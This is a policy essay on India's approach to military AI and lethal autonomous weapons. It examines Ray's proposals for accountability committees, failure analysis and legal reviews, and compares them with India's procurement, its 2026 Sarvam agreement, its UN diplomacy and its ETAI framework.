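When Analytics India Magazine asked how far India was from matching the United States, Ray rejected the comparison. She said India was the world's fourth-largest military spender, but the United States spent nearly ten times as much. She thought India should concentrate on the component technologies of autonomous weapons: sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one picture, and object and face recognition.

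Muntra, a self-driving vehicle that Ray did not count as an autonomous weapon, would need reliable sensors and recognition software to become one. The same components would also be useful in an unarmed surveillance tower, so India could invest in them without first deciding how much autonomy to allow its weapons.

Ray was right that American spending is a poor target for India, but India's spending on military AI is small even relative to its own defence budget. The ministry's 2019 order provided for at most Rs 400 crore a year, which would be less than 0.07% of the 2023–24 defence budget of Rs 5.94 lakh crore (about $73 billion). By some estimates, more than half of that budget goes on personnel and pensions, which leaves less for new equipment.

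### Products and capabilities

In July 2022 the Defence Ministry exhibited 75 AI products and technologies, many of them from the state firms' roadmaps. Its catalogue included autonomous patrol boats, drone swarms, sentry systems, facial recognition, a wearable Mandarin translator and software that predicts when aircraft will need repairs. The ministry classified a few of the products as lethal autonomous weapons.

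The exhibition is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Ray's paper. Within four years of its publication, Indian organisations could make a wide range of AI equipment, including a fast interceptor boat that could patrol autonomously, much like the coastal systems she had recommended. But her criticism was about getting useful equipment to the forces at scale, and the exhibition does not establish whether that has happened. The government has published no evaluations of how well most of the 75 products work, and the catalogue does not show how many the forces have bought.

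Coordination also remained weak. The ministry, 16 state firms, DRDO and the three services all ran projects, and no central body made decisions for all of them. India had no up-to-date strategy that covered both civilian and military AI, and many civilian and military systems could not work together. Separate Futures Commands might have made this worse, because three services planning their own purchases could easily have ended up with three incompatible systems.

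The ministry later acknowledged a shortfall. It had commissioned a pilot study of lethal autonomous weapons with the defence think tank IDSA, and in January 2025 a senior official presented some of the findings. The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities* reports that one of the main challenges was "the gap between our aspirations and the current capabilities of our defence base".

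The official, Samir Kumar Sinha, was the ministry's director-general for acquisition, so he had reason to know what Indian firms could deliver. He said that both public and private manufacturers were in the early stages of putting AI into military platforms. His account makes it hard to blame only state firms, as a reader of Ray's paper might. Sinha also pointed to international export controls on AI components. Ray had argued for domestic production so that India could get equipment suited to its needs. Export controls are another reason for it, since another government could cut off a part that India cannot make.

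In 2023–24 the Indian government reserved a record 75% of its major military equipment budget for domestic producers. It still turned to foreign suppliers for some advanced systems, and in 2023 it approved buying 31 American MQ-9 drones, to be assembled in India.

### The Sarvam agreement

On 27 October 2026, news came that Sarvam, an Indian company that develops its own large AI models, had signed a memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the joint body that serves all three services. This arrangement is much closer to the private partnerships Ray had wanted. Sarvam will design, develop and deploy AI for operations, training and decision support, and provide technical support afterwards, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026). The agreement runs for five years, according to the headline of Deccan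 Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

The work includes fusing data and acquiring targets along the chain from sensor to weapon, while people oversee operational decisions. The services will also share perception systems, which are software that interprets what sensors pick up. These are close to the components Ray told India to invest in.

The three services will use the same underlying models, which should help with coordination and with the problem of scattered orders that Samaddar describes. Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff is doing jointly what Ray wanted each service to do for itself. The joint approach looks better for software that all three need. Chanakya, a division that Sarvam keeps separate from its other business, will do the work.

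Relying so heavily on one supplier carries risks. A flaw in a shared model could affect the Army, Navy and Air Force at once, and after five years the services might struggle to change companies. Ray had wanted a competitive industry, with firms testing their prototypes in front of the people who would use them. The memorandum sets up a framework for projects, but the forces have yet to show they can turn those projects into equipment that works in the field.

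## How India should keep people accountable

In her 2018 paper, Ray proposed that the Futures Commands check new weapons as well as plan their purchase. "Committees on Human Accountability" inside the commands would write principles for buying autonomous systems. She suggested starting with two rules. One would list the cases in which a machine may use lethal force outside a conflict, such as on naval patrol. The other would require a failure analysis of every AI system the forces acquire.

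The first rule fills a gap in the UN guidelines Ray started from. Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, but a coastal drone would operate almost entirely in peacetime, when the law on killing suspects is much stricter.

Ray does not say who would sit on the committees or whether they could stop a purchase. They would belong to the organisation that wanted the weapon, so without a veto or independent members they could easily approve every weapon they reviewed.

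### Failure analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis is an engineering method for working out in advance how a product could go wrong. Ray wanted it to cover internal breakdowns and outside attacks, including hacking and images designed to fool recognition software. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a patrol drone might mistake a fishing boat for an armed intruder:

1. The engineers list possible causes, such as haze, or a type of boat missing from the training images.
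2. They list the effects, from a frightened crew to deaths and a diplomatic crisis.
3. They score the failure from 1 to 10 for severity (9), likelihood (4) and how hard it is to catch in time (7). Multiplying these gives 252.
4. They add a safeguard. An officer must check a second camera before the drone fires, which makes the mistake easier to catch and cuts the last score to 3. The total falls to 108.

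The severity is still 9, because a wrong shot would be just as deadly. Multiplying the scores can also give rare disasters a low total. A failure scored 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 5 for detection gets only 50, less than many minor faults. The committee would therefore need to examine the deadliest failures whatever their total.

The method is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve can fail, but not every image a drone might misidentify, and a software update can introduce new faults. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) describes a proposal from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, to keep reviewing military AI after deployment. Ray's check before purchase would need similar follow-up reviews.

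A failure analysis leaves a written record of how a system can fail, though it does not settle who is to blame for an accident. If the record shows that a drone confuses fishing boats with intruders and an officer approves it anyway, that officer can't later call any resulting deaths unforeseeable.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target without also hitting everyone nearby.

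India has not joined any of the Additional Protocols. Ray attributes this to India's reservations about treating insurgencies and self-determination movements as international armed conflicts, an obvious worry for a government fighting insurgents in Kashmir. She argues that India could still adopt its own accountability policies. India's objection does not concern weapons reviews, and the United States has reviewed its new weapons since the 1970s without ratifying Additional Protocol I.

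A voluntary review is easier to abandon, however. If it threatened to delay an urgent purchase, the Defence Ministry could skip it without breaking a treaty.

### Does accountability help the mission?

Ray expected human accountability to "aid rather than hinder" most missions. She accepted that it could make a weapon less effective in some cases, but thought it would reduce casualties, calm conflicts and keep countries off a "slippery slope toward war without consequences". Her best example is South Korea's sentry guns, which save manpower even though a person decides whether to fire. Otherwise she relied on reasoning about what governments want and gave little evidence from actual operations.

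That reasoning depends on her condition that the state be a democracy with some transparency. Her 2020 essay gives grounds to doubt that India meets it. Ray noted that Home Minister Amit Shah had told parliament in March that the authorities used facial recognition, together with driving licence and voter ID databases, to identify protesters. India also led the world in internet shutdowns, with more than 350 between 2014 and 2019. She called autonomous weapons a focus for the "sharpest anxieties" about governments using new technology for suppression and control, but did not reconsider whether India still met her condition.

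India holds competitive elections, so it meets the democratic requirement, but its transparency is much more doubtful, especially where Ray wanted to use these systems. An internet shutdown makes it harder for residents to publish evidence of a wrongful killing. Voters may not apply much pressure either. In a 2019 Ipsos online poll that Ray cites, 50% of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, the highest share of any country surveyed, while 37% opposed them, mainly because of concerns about accountability.

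Her case for accountability still holds, but India can't rely on public pressure to enforce it, and the committees would need outside members with access to the evidence.

They would also have to approve particular uses, because a system that is acceptable at a border post may be unacceptable at a protest. In *Formulating AI norms*, Ray (2019) compared facial recognition at Hyderabad airport, where a mistake might delay a passenger, with its use by the London police, where a mistake might lead to a wrongful arrest.

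### "Ambivalent by design"

Ray used this phrase for India's diplomacy on autonomous weapons. She thought its representatives were deliberately leaving their options open because the government was trying to protect its security, AI industry and reputation at the same time.

India wants to be free to develop weapons that might help it against Pakistan and China. It has long distrusted arms treaties that restrict some countries more than others. IDSA notes that India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for this reason and rejected the landmine ban because of its border with Pakistan. India did join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which apply the same prohibitions to everyone.

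The economic worry is that strict rules on weapons would also restrict civilian AI. Ray cited a forecast that the AI industry would be worth about $191 billion by 2025. Indian diplomats have repeatedly warned against "stigmatising" the technology.

India also wants other countries to see it as responsible. In 2014 its ambassador, D.B. Venkatesh Varma, said that international rules should not encourage states to settle disputes by force just because one side expects fewer casualties. Ray recommends autonomous systems partly because they put fewer soldiers at risk, so his warning applies to some of her proposals.

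### Three camps and a narrow definition

Ray sorted countries into three camps, while acknowledging that their positions fell along a spectrum.

| Camp | Position | Examples and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutists | Ban fully autonomous weapons | Pakistan feared harm to countries without the technology; Zimbabwe and Chile objected to machines making life-and-death decisions; Morocco feared an arms race |
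| Laissez faireists | No new treaty | The United States and Russia said machines might make fewer mistakes than people; Britain and Australia thought a broad ban premature |
| Regulators | Allow development within limits | Austria and Brazil wanted binding rules on human control; India wanted light regulation; China's position was unclear |

The camps overlap. Chile also joined Austria and Brazil in proposing a treaty on human control, and IDSA lists China among the supporters of a ban. IDSA lists India among the countries that favour human control, but says India leans towards those that consider existing law sufficient.

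India's voting record supports IDSA's description. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views on autonomous weapons and write a report. India voted against. *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) says India thought this would duplicate the work of the UN expert group. The United States, which Ray had put in the laissez-faire camp, voted in favour. Oneindia, a news site, defends India's voting as a way to avoid conflicting international standards.

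India also says that countries need to agree on a definition before they can negotiate a treaty. In March 2019 its delegation listed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon:

- After launch or activation, it works independently until the final phase.
- It navigates, tracks a target and adapts to changes around it.
- It distinguishes friendly from opposing forces.
- It makes its own decisions instead of following pre-programmed actions.
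- It learns, and can choose what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

A sentry gun that automatically shoots anyone who crosses a line would be an autonomous weapon under Ray's definition. But the gun follows a program and doesn't learn, so if India's definition requires a weapon to have all five characteristics, a treaty using that definition would not cover it.

Ray saw the narrow definition as a natural result of India's wish to protect innovation. A broad definition might bring computer vision, voice recognition and sensor fusion under regulation, which all have civilian uses.

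That fear seems exaggerated, because a treaty can restrict a weapon without restricting its components. States have banned blinding laser weapons, for example, and still use lasers for many other military purposes. Bharadwaj and Bhatt present this ban as support for India's view that existing humanitarian law is enough. But the ban required a new, binding protocol, so it is a better argument for a protocol on autonomous weapons than against one.

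### Suppliers and norms

Ray wanted some rules sooner than a treaty could provide them. *Machine-driven weapons need an international system of accountability* (Ray, 2019) begins with the unmarked Russian soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014. Russia denied for a time that they were its own. Ray feared that a state could send autonomous weapons across a border, or give them to insurgents, and similarly deny responsibility by claiming that someone had stolen them.

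Ray proposed that technology companies set up an export control group with government support. Suppliers would have to prove that they had protected their products against theft and hacking, and the group's guidelines would cover who was accountable if that protection failed. This would make a false claim of theft harder to defend, though investigators would still have to trace a wrecked drone to its maker.

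Export controls already cover many of the parts. IDSA lists international controls on drones, sensors and navigation equipment, as well as India's own licensing rules. Ray's proposal added a duty to prove that safeguards were in place. Her choice of leaders is less convincing, and seven months later she argued in *Formulating AI norms* that technology companies were unsuited to lead the creation of AI principles.

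She also wanted India to take a larger part in setting international norms. In *India Must Take the Lead in the AI Norms Race*, she urged Indian diplomats to insist that no nuclear system be fully autonomous and that every decision to use force involve a human chain of command. She said they should also press for international standards on how transparent and explainable military AI must be. Her main worry was that China would rely too heavily on AI in its nuclear forces. She recalled Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers whose judgement helped prevent nuclear war.

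Indian commentators made similar appeals in 2026. Sujan Chinoy of IDSA told a security forum in China that countries should agree on norms during research and defence planning, before AI systems reach the battlefield, according to Business Standard's *Global norms for military AI needed before battlefield deployment* (2026). This is close to Ray's idea of checking weapons before buying them. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Rules about LAWS* (2026) called on India to work with like-minded countries on a consensus-based framework.

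### A ban, or no new rules?

The best argument for a ban is that machines should not decide whom to kill, however accurate they become. Supporters say letting them do so treats people as mere targets and blurs responsibility for their deaths. Mexico argues that a fully autonomous weapon cannot, by definition, meet the standards of accountability in the Geneva Conventions.

Ray's main reply is that the most powerful states will keep developing these weapons. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had explicitly rejected a ban by 2018. The Takshashila Institution also observes that countries are reluctant to give up what they see as a "game-changing" advantage. Ray adds that critics focus on harmful uses and overlook how autonomous systems could protect soldiers and civilians.

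Neither reply answers the moral objection, since a practice can be wrong even if no one can stop it. But Ray concedes that the need for human control would in essence rule out fully autonomous weapons, so her remaining disagreement with supporters of a ban is mostly about human-on-the-loop systems. An opinion piece in Firstpost warns that safeguards can weaken as "human in the loop" becomes "human on the loop" in procurement documents. Ray recommends that change for crowded urban battles, so the warning applies to her proposal.

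Opponents of new rules argue that humanitarian law already covers every weapon, whatever technology it uses. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive harm whether they use a rifle or a drone. Opponents also argue that a treaty written now could be outdated before it came into force, and might block weapons that would have spared civilians.

Ray agrees that humanitarian law applies, but the law cannot hold a machine responsible. If a machine makes a mistake no one intended, it may be hard to show that any person committed a crime. The domestic rules she proposes would help by requiring a record of who approved the weapon and what they knew about its faults. India could adopt them without waiting for a treaty, which she expected to take years.

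Ray was right that binding rules on autonomous weapons would be delayed. She told Analytics India Magazine that most permanent members of the UN Security Council would oppose meaningful restrictions, and that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' requirement for consensus would limit any agreement. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

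According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

India has insisted on keeping the subject within the CCW, and the outcome spares it a treaty it considers premature. But IDSA warned in 2025 that if the expert group failed, supporters of a ban might take the matter to the General Assembly, where they have more votes. Other countries could then write the rules without India.

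### What India has adopted

At home, India has adopted much of Ray's language. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and DRDO's chairman, Samir Kamat, launched ETAI, the framework for assessing military AI, on 17 October 2024. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

The armed forces went further in a joint AI policy drawn up by Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff. Pubby (2026) reports in the Economic Times article *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* that the policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons while promising "meaningful human oversight". In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a review of the policy, Bose found that it also stresses accountability and humanitarian norms. But he wanted more on how accountability would work, on attacks designed to fool AI, and on timelines and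 measurable targets.

| Ray's safeguard | What India has | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Human accountability for force | A commitment in the 2026 policy | The commitment, but not how units apply it |
| Accountability committees | No known equivalent; the Defence AI Council is supposed to review ethical use | The council's duties, but not its decisions |
| Rules on lethal force outside conflict | No known rules specific to autonomous systems | Very little, since forces usually keep such rules secret |
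| Failure analysis before purchase | ETAI criteria for reliability and safety, but no known requirement for this analysis | The principles, but not the test results |
| Legal review of weapons | Acceptance that humanitarian law applies in full | No detailed account of a review procedure |
| Supplier safeguards | Export licensing and an ETAI principle on security | The licensing rules, but not how well suppliers protect their products |

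The largest gap is between principles and enforcement. IDSA says ETAI builds in a human in the loop and compliance with humanitarian law throughout a system's life. Neither is among ETAI's five principles, and a weapon could be reliable, secure and transparent without anyone having to approve its attacks. Gowri found that India's defence AI governance depends on internal practice, with no explicit, enforceable rules and no legal penalties for ignoring that practice.

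The word "oversight" is also vague. It covers both an officer who approves every shot and one who watches twenty drones and can switch them off. Gowri herself describes a gradual move from human in the loop to human on the loop, then to full automation, as confidence grows. Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, who insisted at the February 2026 summit that command responsibility stays with people, also said the forces needed to work out which decisions must be left to people, according to Business Standard's *Command authority will remain paramount*. Ray's rules on lethal force were meant to specify those decisions.

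India's statements at the UN are no more specific. India's *UNSG Submission* (2025) called human judgement and oversight "essential" and favoured regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology. It said India was still developing ETAI, although the framework had been launched the year before. On 21 October 2026, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India had developed the framework, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). She mentioned reliability, safety and transparency, but the report of her speech does not mention who would answer for a failure. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India called for human oversight again in November.

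Ray warned in *Formulating AI norms* that broad principles are dangerous when governments apply them unevenly or not at all, and said the consequences of breaking them should be clear. India could meet part of that standard without a new law or a Futures Command. Its Defence Acquisition Procedure, revised in April 2024, already has a chapter that covers AI projects. The defence ministry could use that chapter to require three things before it signs a contract: a failure analysis, a legal review and the name of the official who accepted the remaining risks.
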